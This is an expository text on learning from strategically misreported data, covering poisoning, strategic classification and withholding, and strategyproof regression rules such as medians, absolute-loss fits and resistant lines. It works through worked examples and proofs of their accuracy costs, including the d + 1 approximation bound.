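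**Data poisoning.** Diochnos defines a poisoner as someone who has a budget of examples to add or alter and chooses which ones to target, whereas under noise a random process determines which examples can be tampered with. For example, a spammer might add a hundred advertisements to a spam filter's training set and label them as legitimate mail. Poisoning can overlap with strategic misreporting, since this spammer also wants a model that serves their interests. A saboteur who doesn't mind getting worse predictions differs more clearly from a strategic reporter.

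Incentives don't stop such a saboteur. Suppose three sources have true values 0, 1 and 2, and the learner takes the median, 1. If the source with the value 0 reports 100, the median rises to 2. A source that wants a prediction near 0 would never do this, but a saboteur would. The median still limits the damage, since the result can't go above the highest honest report, but this is due to its robustness to outliers, not its strategyproofness.

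*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes misreporting to influence which classifier the learner chooses, as in the work of Dekel and colleagues, from misreporting to get a better result from a classifier the learner has already chosen. Hardt and co-authors studied the second case in 2016 under the name "strategic classification". People respond to a known decision rule by changing their features at deployment, which usually takes money or effort.

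Zhang and Conitzer describe a non-profit lender that wants to serve only people with low savings, while applicants can hide money before the bank issues a statement. In their simplest numerical example, applied to this lender, half of the applicants have high savings and should be refused, half have low savings and should be accepted, and everyone can appear one level poorer than they are. A lender that learns from honest historical data would accept statements that show low savings. Applicants with high savings would then hide some money and get in too, so half of all decisions would be wrong. Accepting only statements that show no savings makes every decision correct, because only applicants with low savings can reach that level. The training data were accurate, and the error came from assuming that future applicants would present themselves in the same way.

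In strategic withholding, people may leave out any of their features but can't alter the values they reveal. In an example from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, a college admits students on two tests, the SAT and the ACT, with scores that are either high or low. Some applicants took only one test, and the college can't distinguish them from those who hide a score. If the college ignores this possibility, its best rule is to accept anyone with a high SAT score and anyone who submits only a high ACT score. With the example's probabilities, this rule would be wrong for 25% of applicants if everyone reported all their scores. But applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score hide the SAT score, which raises the error to 30%. The best rule that accounts for hiding accepts only applicants with a high SAT score and is wrong for 27.5%. It rejects promising applicants who took only the ACT, because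 accepting them would also let in those who hide a low SAT score. If everyone had to take both tests, the college could reject incomplete applications.

In **performative prediction**, a model's predictions change the distribution of the data it will later face, whether or not anyone intends this. Suppose that when a traffic app forecasts a journey of f minutes, enough drivers change their route that the journey takes 60 − f/2 minutes. A forecast of 60 produces a journey of 30. Retraining on each new outcome gives forecasts of 30, 45, 37.5 and so on, which approach 40, the only forecast that comes true. Every recorded journey time is correct. Strategic misreporting involves a similar feedback, but the truth stays the same and only the reports change.

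### A dataset as a message

In most of these problems, the learner trains on whatever data it receives. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* considers a learner that treats the dataset as a message from a single user and infers what it can about the user's true data. The user holds a private dataset and may send any dataset in its place. There is no penalty for sending a false one, and the learner can't verify what it receives. But the learner knows how likely each private dataset is, and each side knows the other's goals.

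In the simplest version, the model has one parameter. If training on the true data would give w, the learner wants to deploy w and the user wants w + b, where b > 0 measures the conflict of interest. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the deployed value and the one it wants. In the paper's loan example, the user wants a more lenient scoring rule than the learner. Because only the gap between the two goals matters, the same mathematics applies when a platform slants its recommendations and a user wants unbiased ones. Users can therefore misreport to defend themselves, and the paper presents its algorithms mainly as protection for users.

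In an equilibrium, the user sends the report that is best for it given how the learner interprets reports, and the learner chooses the model that is best for it given what it infers about the true data from the report using Bayes' rule. Fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because if the learner believed every report, the user would report data that lead to w + b. An uninformative equilibrium always exists, in which the user sends the same report whatever its data and the learner ignores it.

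The main theorem for one parameter gives the condition for something better. If w lies between 0 and 1, with every value in that range possible, a report can influence the model in equilibrium exactly when there is a cutoff t such that

t + b = (average of w below t + average of w above t) / 2.

The user then reveals only whether w is below or above t, and the learner deploys the average of w on that side. At w = t, the user's ideal value t + b lies halfway between the two averages, so the user is indifferent. The user prefers the lower average when w is below t and the higher one when w is above t, so it has no reason to lie about which side w is on.

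If all values of w are equally likely, the averages are t/2 and (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b. The cutoff is above 0 only if b < 1/4, so no useful communication is possible with a larger conflict. For b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the learner deploys either 0.15 or 0.65. A smaller conflict allows finer categories. The maximum number of categories is the largest n for which 2b·n(n − 1) < 1, which is two for b = 0.1 and seven for b = 0.01.

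Both the learner and the user do worse because the learner can't trust the user's reports. With b = 0.1, the learner's expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the user and zero if the user were honest. The user's expected loss is always higher than the learner's by b², here 0.01, so the user would also do better if it could prove that it was honest.

The user can be more honest when the model has several parameters, because the two sides disagree only along the direction of the bias. If w is equally likely to fall in any direction from its average, some influential equilibrium exists however large the bias is. If the part of w along the bias is independent of the rest, then in some equilibrium the user reveals the rest exactly and is vague only about the disputed part. For arbitrary distributions, finding the user's best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known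 efficient method solves every case.

In experiments that varied the bias, users gained on average from strategic reporting in all eight combinations of four real datasets and two types of model, although the spread was often larger than the average gain. Results were less consistent when random noise affected how the learner read the reports, and on the census data users lost on average. The experiments compared strategic reports with reports that the learner ignores, so the gains reflect the value of communicating at all, not an advantage of lying over honesty. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the true distribution of w, which a real company could only estimate.

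The learner in this model can't commit to how it will use a report. Suppose instead that, with b = 0.1, it commits to deploying the reported w plus 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. Honesty is then the user's best choice, because it produces the user's ideal value or the closest one allowed. The learner's expected squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.009. But the commitment has to be credible, because after an honest report of 0.6, the learner would do better deploying 0.6 than the 0.7 it committed to.

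## Strategyproof regression when each source reports one label

A designer who can commit to a learning rule still has to find one under which no source can gain by lying. If the model is a single constant, the median is such a rule.

Suppose five sources have the true values 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, so the median is 4. The source at 7 would like a higher result, but any report above 4 leaves two reports on each side of 4, so the median doesn't change. It can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which makes the result worse for it. For example, a report of 3 gives a median of 3.

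The median is also group-strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. To raise the median above 4, at least one of the sources at 1, 2 and 4 has to report more than 4, and the median then moves further from that source's true value. Lowering the median hurts at least one of the sources at 4, 7 and 9 in the same way.

With an even number of sources, the usual convention of averaging the two middle reports would break strategyproofness, because for two sources that average is the mean. Chen and colleagues instead fix in advance whether the rule returns the lower or the upper middle report.

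The median also minimises total absolute loss. Raising the constant from 4 to 4.1 moves it 0.1 closer to two sources and 0.1 further from three, and lowering it to 3.9 does the same. This is the description of the median that carries over to regression.

### Phantom values

The median belongs to a larger family of rules that Moulin (1980) described in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* for sources with single-peaked preferences. The designer fixes n + 1 numbers, called phantoms, before seeing any reports. The rule returns the median of the n reports and the n + 1 phantoms. Hossain and Shah restate the theorem that these generalised medians are exactly the strategyproof rules that treat all sources alike.

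With five sources there are six phantoms. Placing three at minus infinity and three at plus infinity gives the ordinary median of the reports. Placing five at minus infinity and one at plus infinity gives the lowest report. If all six are at 3, they make up a majority of the eleven numbers, so the rule returns 3 whatever the sources report. Moulin excludes rules that ignore the reports in this way by also requiring efficiency, which means that no other result would be better for some source without being worse for another. With this requirement, fewer phantoms than sources are enough.

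Phantoms also explain the 0.30 equilibrium in the 70–30 example. With ten sources, the phantoms are the fixed numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 from the equilibrium formula. In ascending order, the first ten of the 21 numbers are 0, 0.1, and eight copies of 0.2 (seven sources and one phantom). The median is the eleventh number, which is the phantom at 0.3.

Each phantom is the mean when k of the ten sources report 1 and the others report 0. Hossain and Shah cite a theorem that extends this pattern to other loss functions. If the learner minimises the sum of errors raised to the power p, the phantom for k is the constant it would return for k reports of 1 and n − k reports of 0. With ten sources, p = 3 and k = 3, the phantom is √3/(√7 + √3), or about 0.40, the equilibrium mentioned earlier for cubed errors.

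### The absolute-loss theorem

Dekel and colleagues extended the median's strategyproofness from fitting a constant to regression. Each source i supplies one label for a public input xᵢ and cares only about the prediction at that input. The hypothesis class must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its models. Constants, straight lines and linear models with any number of variables qualify, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't.

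The rule finds the models with the smallest total absolute loss on the reports. If several models tie, it returns the one with the smallest value of a strictly convex function that the designer chose in advance, such as the sum of squared coefficients. This tie-break selects only one model because a strictly convex function's value at a mixture of two different models is lower than the same mixture of their values. The theorem is that this rule is group-strategyproof.

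To prove it, take any coalition and hold everyone else's reports fixed, whether honest or not. Let f be the model the rule returns if the coalition's members report honestly, and g the model it returns if they lie. Suppose no member is worse off under g. The following steps, which slightly simplify the original proof, show that g must be the same model as f.

1. Replace each member's false report with g(xᵢ), the prediction that the lie produces. This lowers g's loss by the whole distance between the old report and g(xᵢ), and no other model's loss can fall by more. The rule therefore still returns g, because any model that ties with g now also tied with it before and lost the tie-break.

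2. Take a small step from f towards g, to the mixture (1 − α)f + αg. Consider a member whose prediction is lower under g than under f. Since g is no further than f from this member's true value, the true value must lie below f(xᵢ). So does the false report, g(xᵢ). A small enough step therefore brings the prediction closer to both by exactly the same distance. The same reasoning applies, in the other direction, to members whose prediction is higher under g. Everyone outside the coalition makes the same report in both cases. The step therefore changes the total loss by the same amount on the honest data and on the false data.

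3. On the honest data, f has the smallest possible loss, so the step can't reduce the loss there. By step 2, it can't reduce the loss on the false data either. But total absolute loss is convex, so if g had a smaller loss than f on the false data, every step from f towards g would reduce it. It follows that f and g tie on the false data. The mixture ties with them there, and by step 2 it also ties with f on the honest data.

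4. Since f and g tie on the false data and the rule returned g, the tie-break value of g is no higher than that of f. If f and g were different models, strict convexity would give the mixture a lower tie-break value than f. The rule would then have returned the mixture on the honest data instead of f. So f and g are the same model.

Any lie that changes the model therefore hurts at least one of the liars. Step 2 depends on absolute loss, because its slope is the same at every distance. Under squared loss, the same small step toward a report reduces the loss more when the report is farther away, so a source can move the model further by exaggerating.

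The two sources with true values 2 and 0 show why the designer must choose the tie-break in advance. Every constant between 0 and 2 has a total absolute loss of 2. If the rule returned the midpoint of the tied constants, it would return the mean, 1, which source A could raise by exaggerating. If the designer instead fixes (c − 1)² as the tie-break function, the rule returns 1 whether A honestly reports 2 or exaggerates to 4.

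Chen and colleagues show that the designer can also give sources different weights and add a convex penalty on the model, as long as neither depends on the reports. In step 2, a weight multiplies both changes in a source's loss by the same number, and the penalty changes equally on both datasets. A strictly convex penalty prevents ties. When the model is a constant c, a phantom at α is equivalent to a penalty of |c − α|, so the extended family includes every generalised median. Huang and colleagues choose weights that make absolute loss more accurate.

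Quantile regression is a closely related method that weights errors differently when predictions are too low than when they are too high. Chen and colleagues report that it isn't strategyproof. In their example with 20 sources and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they say a source at x = 13.9 with the true value 7.4 gains by reporting 2,000. This counterexample appears to be mistaken. With the published coordinates, the line fitted to the true values passes through (23.0, 6.6) and (71.2, 33.2) and predicts about 1.6 for this source. Its true value is already above the line, so raising the report to 2,000 doesn't change the line. The four-step proof also works with unequal weights, because the true value and the false report in step 2 lie on the same side of the prediction.

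### Why squared loss fails

The three-source line from earlier, with points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 3), shows the difference between the two losses. Least squares predicts 1 for the middle source, whose true value is 0. Because this source's input is the average of the three inputs, the prediction there is the mean of the three reports. The source can therefore bring the prediction to 0 by reporting −3. This lowers the whole line by 1 and raises the error for each outer source from 0.5 to 1.5.

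Under absolute loss, the fitted line is y = 1.5x. It passes through both outer points and predicts 1.5 for the middle source. Moving one end of the line by 1 moves the middle by only 0.5, so the loss added at the end exceeds any loss saved in the middle. This is true whatever the middle source reports, so that source can't move the line. It is also worse off than it would be under least squares with honest reports from everyone.

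Dekel and colleagues prove that sources can gain by lying under empirical risk minimisation with many losses besides squared loss. Their converse applies to any loss that is an increasing, strictly convex function of the distance between prediction and label, with a slope that grows without bound. If the hypothesis class is convex, contains at least two models, and cannot fit every combination of labels at the given inputs, then for some true labels a source can gain by lying. In fact, every source can gain if its prediction differs from its true label and some model in the class matches that label.

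Suppose the prediction for a source is too high when it reports honestly. Some other model predicts its true value but has a higher loss on the other sources' labels. Because the slope of the loss grows without bound, the source can report a value so low that the current model's total loss exceeds the other model's. The learner then lowers the prediction, possibly below the true value. Since the prediction changes continuously with the report, a milder lie can make it equal the true value. Limits on reports may rule out such an extreme lie, but as noted earlier, a small exaggeration is enough for powers above 1.

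The converse doesn't cover strictly convex losses with a bounded slope, such as ln(1 + eᵃ) for an error of size a, but these don't prevent manipulation either. With two sources and a constant model, minimizing any increasing, strictly convex loss gives the midpoint of the reports, which is the manipulable mean.

Losses that grow more slowly at larger distances can also reward misreporting. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, four sources have the true values 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the learner minimises the sum of the square roots of the distances. If every source reports truthfully, the result is 2. If the source at 6 reports 4 instead, the result becomes 4, which is closer to its true value.

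### Resistant lines

Medians can also produce a strategyproof line without minimising any loss. *Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression* (Perote Peña and Perote Peña, 2003) proposed a family of such methods, the clockwise repeated median estimators, for data with one input variable. The family includes the resistant line, an older statistical method that was used with half the students in the Valencia experiment.

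The resistant line uses a group of sources with low inputs and a group with high inputs. The learner computes the slope from each point in the left group to each point in the right group, takes the median slope for each left point, and then takes the median of those medians. The line passes through the pair of points that produced this slope. Suppose the left group is (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 5), and the right group is (4, 5), (5, 9) and (6, 4):

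| Left point | Slope to (4, 5) | Slope to (5, 9) | Slope to (6, 4) | Median slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1.67 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| (2, 5) | 0.00 | 1.33 | −0.25 | 0.00 |

The median of the last column is 1, which gives the line y = x + 1 through (0, 1) and (4, 5). Each group has one point above the line, one below it and one on it.

Perote and colleagues explain why lying doesn't help. The source at x = 5 has the true value 9 and a prediction of 6. Any report above 6 leaves the line unchanged. If the source reports 3, its point falls below the line and the line becomes y = 0.5x + 1, which moves its prediction further from 9, to 3.5. The two sources on the line could move it in either direction, but they already have exact predictions.

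In the general version, the designer chooses any two sets of sources, S and S′. The learner compares clockwise angles instead of slopes because a point in S′ may lie to the left of a point in S. Perote Peña and Perote Peña claimed that the method is strategyproof whenever S is contained in S′ or the two sets don't overlap. Chen and colleagues found an error in the proof and gave a counterexample for each case.

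In one of them, S contains (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1.9), and S′ contains (0, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). When every source is honest, the line is y = 1. The source at x = 4 has the true value 3, so its prediction is 2 too low. If it reports 1.8, the line becomes y = 0.1x + 1.4 and its prediction rises to 1.8. Its reported point stays above the original line, so the argument that the resistant line is strategyproof does not apply. The two sets alternate along the x-axis, and the lie changes the median angle from (5, 1.9), which changes the point in S that determines the line.

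Chen and colleagues show that the method is group-strategyproof under narrower conditions: S and S′ are the same set, a vertical line separates them, or they don't overlap and one of them contains a single source. In the last case, the fitted line always passes through the lone source's point, which makes that source close to a dictator. A vertical line separates the two groups in the Valencia experiment, so the error doesn't affect it.

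All these valid cases belong to a simpler family, the generalised resistant lines. The designer picks two groups separated by a vertical line, and a rank for each group. The learner then finds the line for which the residual (label minus prediction) at the chosen rank is zero in each group. Choosing the middle rank in both groups gives the ordinary resistant line.

### More than one input variable

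A linear model with d input variables has d + 1 coefficients, so the natural extension uses d + 1 groups and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line. With two variables, such as a shop's floor area and the local population, the learner would need three groups and a plane that makes one chosen residual in each group zero.

The ham sandwich theorem partly settles whether such a plane exists. In its popular three-dimensional form, one straight cut can halve two slices of bread and a piece of ham, wherever the three lie. A version for finite sets of points guarantees a hyperplane that halves every set and passes through at least one point in each. But there may be several such hyperplanes, and if the designer wants a rank other than the median, there may be none.

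Chen and colleagues draw on a refinement by Steiger and Zhao, who showed that a unique hyperplane exists for any choice of ranks if the groups are well separated and the points avoid certain coincidences. That result allows the grouping to depend on the labels, which would give sources a new way to manipulate the outcome. Chen and colleagues therefore require the separation to hold for the public inputs alone. For any selection of groups, some hyperplane in the input space must separate them from the rest. With two variables, the three groups have to sit roughly like the corners of a triangle, so that no straight line passes through all three of the areas they cover. Chen and colleagues also drop the condition about coincidences.

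This separation leads to a short proof of group strategyproofness. Two different planes over a two-variable input space give equal predictions along at most a straight line, and that line can't pass through all three groups. So at least one group lies entirely on one side of the line, where one plane is higher than the other for every source.

Now suppose a coalition's lies change the plane, and let G be a group whose predictions all move in the same direction. Say they rise, and let k be the chosen rank in G. Under the original plane, at least k sources in G had labels at or below their predictions. If all of these sources had kept the same reports, their residuals would now be negative, and the k-th smallest residual in G could not be zero. At least one of them must therefore have lied. Its true label was at or below its old prediction, and its prediction has risen, so it is worse off.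 The same argument in reverse covers falling predictions, and the proof works for any number of variables.

The same comparison shows that no two hyperplanes can satisfy the same combination of ranks. A counting argument shows that a hyperplane always exists for each combination. When no extra points fall on the hyperplanes through one point from each group, there are as many of these hyperplanes as combinations of ranks. Each hyperplane satisfies exactly one combination, and no two share one, so every combination has a hyperplane.

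The practical difficulty is finding suitable groups. Chen and colleagues don't know whether, with two or more input variables, a designer can always form separated groups that each contain a fixed share of the sources. If one group has to be very small, its members may have a lot of influence over the model. Minimising absolute loss avoids this problem because it needs no groups.

### What every strategyproof rule has in common

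Chen and colleagues also describe what any strategyproof regression rule must do, whether or not it uses medians or absolute loss. Fix the reports of everyone except source i. A rule is strategyproof exactly when, for every source and every such set of reports, there are two limits ℓᵢ ≤ hᵢ, possibly infinite, such that

prediction for source i = median(yᵢ, ℓᵢ, hᵢ),

where yᵢ is the source's report. A source whose true value lies between the limits gets an exact prediction, and any other source gets the nearer limit.

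In the resistant-line example, the source at x = 5 has limits of 3.5 and 6. On the three-point line, absolute loss makes both limits 1.5 for the middle source, so that source's report has no effect on its own prediction. The outer two sources have infinite limits. If a rule always passes through as many data points as it has coefficients, a designer can find any source's limits by running the rule twice, once with an extremely low report from that source and once with an extremely high one.

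This characterisation can be used to test a given rule, but it doesn't show how to construct one. The limits for different sources can't be chosen separately, because all the predictions must lie on the same line or hyperplane. Moulin solved the corresponding equations for constant functions, which give everyone the same prediction, but Chen and colleagues found no explicit formula for regression.

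Moulin proved that strategyproofness and group strategyproofness coincide when the fitted function is a constant. They need not coincide in regression, as the earlier rule that swaps two sources' labels shows. Under that rule, ℓᵢ = hᵢ for both sources. Chen and colleagues show that rules with this property, called impartial rules, exist for any number of sources. When the fitted function is a straight line and the sources have different inputs, a coalition can manipulate every impartial rule except those that ignore all reports.

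Both characterisations require a rule to be strategyproof for every single-peaked preference, including that of a source that minds an overestimate far more than an underestimate. If the designer knows that all sources care only about distance, other rules become possible. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows this for the choice of a single value. For example, a rule could take the median and return 0 or 2, whichever is closer, with ties going to 0. A source that cares only about distance can't gain by lying. But a source at 0.9 that strongly dislikes underestimates might prefer 2 to 0, and could then gain by reporting a higher value. The characterisations may therefore omit some rules that are strategyproof for absolute or squared loss.

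### The premises behind the proofs

The absolute-loss and resistant-hyperplane theorems hold regardless of how the data arose, but depend on what sources can misreport and what they care about.

Features must be public, or a source could gain by misreporting them. On the three-point line, the middle source could report its label of 0 honestly but claim that its input is 3 instead of 1. The learner would then receive (0, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 0). The line with the smallest absolute loss is now y = 0, which gives the source exactly the prediction it wants at its real input. A retailer knows its shops' locations and sizes, but it may have to accept other features without checking them.

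Each source must also supply only one label. Group strategyproofness guarantees that a lying coalition hurts at least one of its members, and the theorem relies on that member refusing to take part. A company that owns several data points may accept a worse prediction at one of them to get better predictions at the others.

Finally, each source must care only about the prediction at its own point. The source at x = 0 on the three-point line gets an exact prediction under absolute loss. If it instead wanted the prediction at x = 1 to be 0, it could achieve that by reporting −3, which would change the line to y = 3x − 3. Similarly, the raters in the search example want to influence results for queries they never scored.

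Dekel and colleagues give an example that fits these premises better. A system learns the capacities of service providers, such as internet routers or remote processors, and uses its predictions to divide work among them. A provider loses revenue if its predicted capacity is too low and gets overloaded if it is too high, so it wants its own prediction to be accurate and may not care whether the others are.

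The "true value" in the theorems is the prediction a source most wants, which need not be a fact about the world. Huang and colleagues mention home valuation as a common use of linear regression. An owner who pays tax on the valuation may want it as low as possible. Minimising absolute loss would give this owner no reason to hide that wish, but reporting it honestly would mean giving a very low number, not the market value of the house.

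## How much accuracy strategyproof regression gives up

When every source is honest, least squares achieves the smallest total squared error of any linear model. A strategyproof rule must return a different model for some data, so it gives up some accuracy. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 3), the total squared error is 1.5 for the least-squares line and 2.25 for the line that minimizes absolute loss, which is 1.5 times as much.

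Huang and colleagues call the worst case of this ratio the price of strategyproofness. It is the approximation ratio for squared error, measured against least squares on the true labels. This benchmark is demanding, because least squares achieves it only if nobody lies.

### The gap left in 2018

Chen and colleagues showed that the price of minimising absolute loss is at most n, the number of sources. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

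squared error of the absolute-loss fit ≤ (its total absolute error)² ≤ (total absolute error of least squares)² ≤ n × squared error of least squares.

The first inequality holds because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The second holds because the rule minimises total absolute error, and the third follows from Cauchy–Schwarz.

The loss in accuracy can come close to that limit. Suppose the model is a line through the origin. One source at x = 10 has true value 10, and eleven sources at x = 1 have true value 0. A slope of 1 fits the distant source but misses the others by 11 in total, while a slope of 0 misses only the distant source, by 10. Minimizing absolute loss therefore gives a slope of 0, with a squared error of 100. Least squares gives a slope of about 0.90, with a squared error of about 9.9. The ratio of the squared errors is 10.1 with 12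 sources, and it keeps growing if the distant source moves further out and more sources are added at x = 1.

Chen and colleagues also proved that for some inputs no strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. Their argument is easiest to follow with two sources, A and B, and a constant model. If B's report is fixed at its true value, 0, a strategyproof rule must return the median of A's report and two limits, ℓ and h, as the previous section explained.

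- If h is above 0, let A's true value be h. The rule returns h, which misses B by h, so the squared error is h². The mean would miss both sources by h/2, for a total of h²/2.
- If h is 0 or less, let A's true value be 1. The rule returns 0 or less and misses A by at least 1, while the mean's total squared error is 1/2.

The ratio is at least 2 in both cases. (If A has no upper limit, any large enough true value works in place of h.)

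With 100,000 sources, these results left the best possible approximation ratio between 2 and 100,000. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues showed that it is d + 1, where d is the number of free coefficients, including any intercept. A straight line has two coefficients, so its ratio is 3. A model with ten input variables and an intercept has a ratio of 12, whether there are a hundred sources or a million.

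### Weighting errors by leverage

The rule that achieves this price still minimises absolute errors, but it gives some sources more weight than others. The weights come from leverage, a standard quantity in statistics. A source's leverage is the amount by which its own least-squares prediction moves when its report rises by 1. On the three-source line, the source at x = 2 got a prediction of 5t/6 when it reported t, so its leverage is 5/6. The leverage of the source at x = 0 is also 5/6, by symmetry, and that of the middle source is 1/3. For a straight line, the formula is

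τᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average input. In general, τᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X has one row of inputs per source. The leverages always add up to d. Here they add up to 5/6 + 1/3 + 5/6 = 2.

Huang and colleagues' rule chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ √τᵢ · |ỹᵢ − β·xᵢ|,

and breaks ties in favour of the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The leverages depend only on the public inputs, so no source can change its weight by misreporting, and the rule is group-strategyproof for the same reason as any absolute loss with fixed weights.

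In the example with 12 sources, the distant source has a leverage of 100/111 and each of the others has 1/111. Taking square roots gives the distant source ten times the weight of any other. The rule now picks the slope 1, with a squared error of 11, which is only 1.11 times the minimum.

For a constant model, every leverage is 1/n, so the weights are equal and the rule is the median, whose squared error can be up to twice the minimum. On the three-source line, the weights are about 0.91, 0.58 and 0.91, and the rule returns y = 1.5x, just as unweighted absolute loss does. Its squared error is 2.25 and the minimum is 1.5, so the ratio is 1.5, half the bound of 3.

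### Why the ratio is at most d + 1

Let r* be the list of least-squares errors on the true labels, and r̂ the list of errors of the weighted rule on the same labels. Least squares makes r* orthogonal to every change in the predictions that the linear model can make. By Pythagoras, the weighted rule's squared error is therefore the minimum squared error plus D², where D is the distance between its predictions and those of least squares. It remains to show that D² is at most d times the minimum.

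Let W(r) = Σᵢ √τᵢ·|rᵢ| be the quantity that the rule minimises. Huang and colleagues prove that

D ≤ W(r̂) ≤ W(r*) ≤ √d · ‖r*‖,

where ‖r*‖² is the minimum squared error.

The square roots come from the left-hand inequality. Moving source i's label by 1 moves the list of least-squares predictions by a distance of √τᵢ. If the labels start on the rule's model and move to their true values one source at a time, the total movement of the predictions, D, is therefore at most Σᵢ √τᵢ·|r̂ᵢ|. The middle inequality holds because the rule minimises W over a set of models that includes the least-squares model. The last follows from Cauchy–Schwarz again, because the leverages add up to d. Squaring gives D² ≤ d·‖r*‖², so the total error is at most d + 1 times the minimum.

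On the three-source line, the four quantities are 0.87, 0.87, 1.49 and 1.73. The left-hand inequality holds with equality there, and the bound is loose because the rule's W is much smaller than the least-squares model's.

For other inputs, the error ratio can reach the bound. Suppose one source at x = 0 and another at x = 2 each have a true value of 0, and four sources at x = 1 each have a true value of 3. Least squares returns the flat line y = 2, with a squared error of 12. Many lines tie for the smallest weighted absolute error, including y = 0 and y = 3, and the tie-break selects y = 0. Its squared error is 36, three times the minimum. Selecting y = 3 would give a ratio of 1.5 on these labels, but Huang and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 for these six inputs.

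The guarantee also covers models with restricted coefficients if the set of permitted coefficients is closed and convex. The bound is then k + 1, where k is the number of independent directions in which the coefficients can still vary. For example, fixing one coefficient of a straight line in advance leaves k = 1, so the bound is 2.

According to the paper's statement on AI use, the researchers proposed the weighted rule, and OpenAI's GPT then derived the rule's d + 1 guarantee and extended the argument to restricted coefficients.

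### Two kinds of honest lottery

Randomisation can reduce the loss of accuracy, but only under the weaker standard of strategyproofness in expectation, which requires only that lying bring no gain on average. Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009), in *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, contrast this with universal truthfulness. A universally truthful rule, such as random dictator, picks a strategyproof rule at random and applies it, so honesty is best even for someone who already knows which rule was picked.

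Universal strategyproofness does not improve the worst case, where the best possible ratio is still d + 1. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) proves a similar limit for the related problem of choosing a point on a line to minimise the largest distance to any source. No lottery over countably many strategyproof rules can guarantee a ratio below 2 there. Procaccia and Tennenholtz had already reached 1.5 with a rule that is strategyproof only in expectation. It returns the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4, and their midpoint with probability 1/2.

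*Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) also achieves a ratio of 1.5 for squared error and a constant model. Its rule returns the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the report of a randomly drawn source, a method known as random dictator. The mean has a ratio of 1 and random dictator has a ratio of exactly 2, so mixing them equally gives exactly 1.5 for every set of true values. The paper proves that no rule that is strategyproof in expectation can do better when sources care about absolute error.

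A source can't expect to gain by lying. If it raises its report by δ, the mean moves by δ/n, so it gets at most δ/n closer to the source's true value. The rule returns the mean with probability 1/2, so the expected gain is at most δ/(2n). With probability 1/(2n), the rule instead returns this source's report, which is now off by δ, so the expected loss is also δ/(2n).

In the example of two sources with true values 2 and 0, source A, whose true value is 2, neither gains nor loses by reporting 4 instead. If A reports 2, the rule returns 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, so A's expected absolute error is 1. If A reports 4, the rule returns 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, and A's expected absolute error is still 1. However, the expected total squared error rises from 3 to 8.

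A designer can penalize lying by drawing a single source more often. If the rule does so with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, exaggerating by δ leaves the source worse off by at least 0.2δ/n, and the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.6. That seems a sensible trade, since some students in the Valencia experiment misreported even when they couldn't gain by it.

The balance also depends on how A judges errors. If A cares about squared error, reporting honestly gives it an expected loss of 1.5, and reporting 8/3 reduces this to about 1.33. If A learns in advance that the rule will return the mean, it can report 4 and get exactly what it wants.

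*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) notes that truthfulness in expectation makes honesty a dominant strategy only for participants who maximise their expected value, while universal truthfulness doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) reports that some researchers consider it too strong to assume participants maximise expected value, and shows how to remove that assumption for auctions without changing who wins what. But an auctioneer can adjust what bidders pay, and the regression rules described here involve no payments.

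### Fitting some reports exactly

Huang and colleagues extend the Feldman–Wilf rule to linear regression. Their method, partial interpolation, has three steps:

1. Draw b sources at random, where b is between 0 and d.
2. Require the model to match those sources' reports exactly.
3. Use the remaining d − b degrees of freedom to minimise the squared error on all the reports.

When b = 0, this is least squares. When b = d, the drawn reports determine the whole model, and the method is volume sampling, which Dereziński and Warmuth (2017) developed in *Unbiased estimates for linear regression via volume sampling* to fit a model when labels are expensive.

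The draw favours sources whose inputs are spread out. For a straight line and b = 2, the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to the squared distance between its two inputs. On the three-source line, the outer pair has probability 2/3 and each neighbouring pair has probability 1/6. In general, the probability of drawing a set B is det(H_B) divided by the number of ways to choose b items from d, where H_B contains the rows and columns of H for the sources in B. The designer can draw one source at a time instead of listing all the sets, and each draw makes sources with similar inputs less likely to follow.

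With b = 1, the probability of drawing a source is its leverage divided by d. The three-source line then has these possible outcomes:

| Source drawn | Probability | Fitted line | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 5/12 | y = 1.2x | 1.8 |
| x = 1 | 1/6 | y = 1.5x − 1.5 | 4.5 |
| x = 2 | 5/12 | y = 1.8x − 0.6 | 1.8 |

The expected squared error is 2.25, or 1.5 times the minimum.

The accuracy guarantee for b = 1 has a short proof. Making the model match source i adds (rᵢ*)²/τᵢ to the minimum squared error, and the rule draws source i with probability τᵢ/d. The leverages cancel, so the expected extra error is Σ(rᵢ*)²/d, which is the minimum divided by d. For larger b, the determinants cancel in a similar way, and the ratio of expected to minimum error is at most (d + 1)/(d − b + 1). This bound rises with b, so a small b is better for accuracy. On the three-source line, the bound is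 1, 1.5 and 3 for b = 0, 1 and 2.

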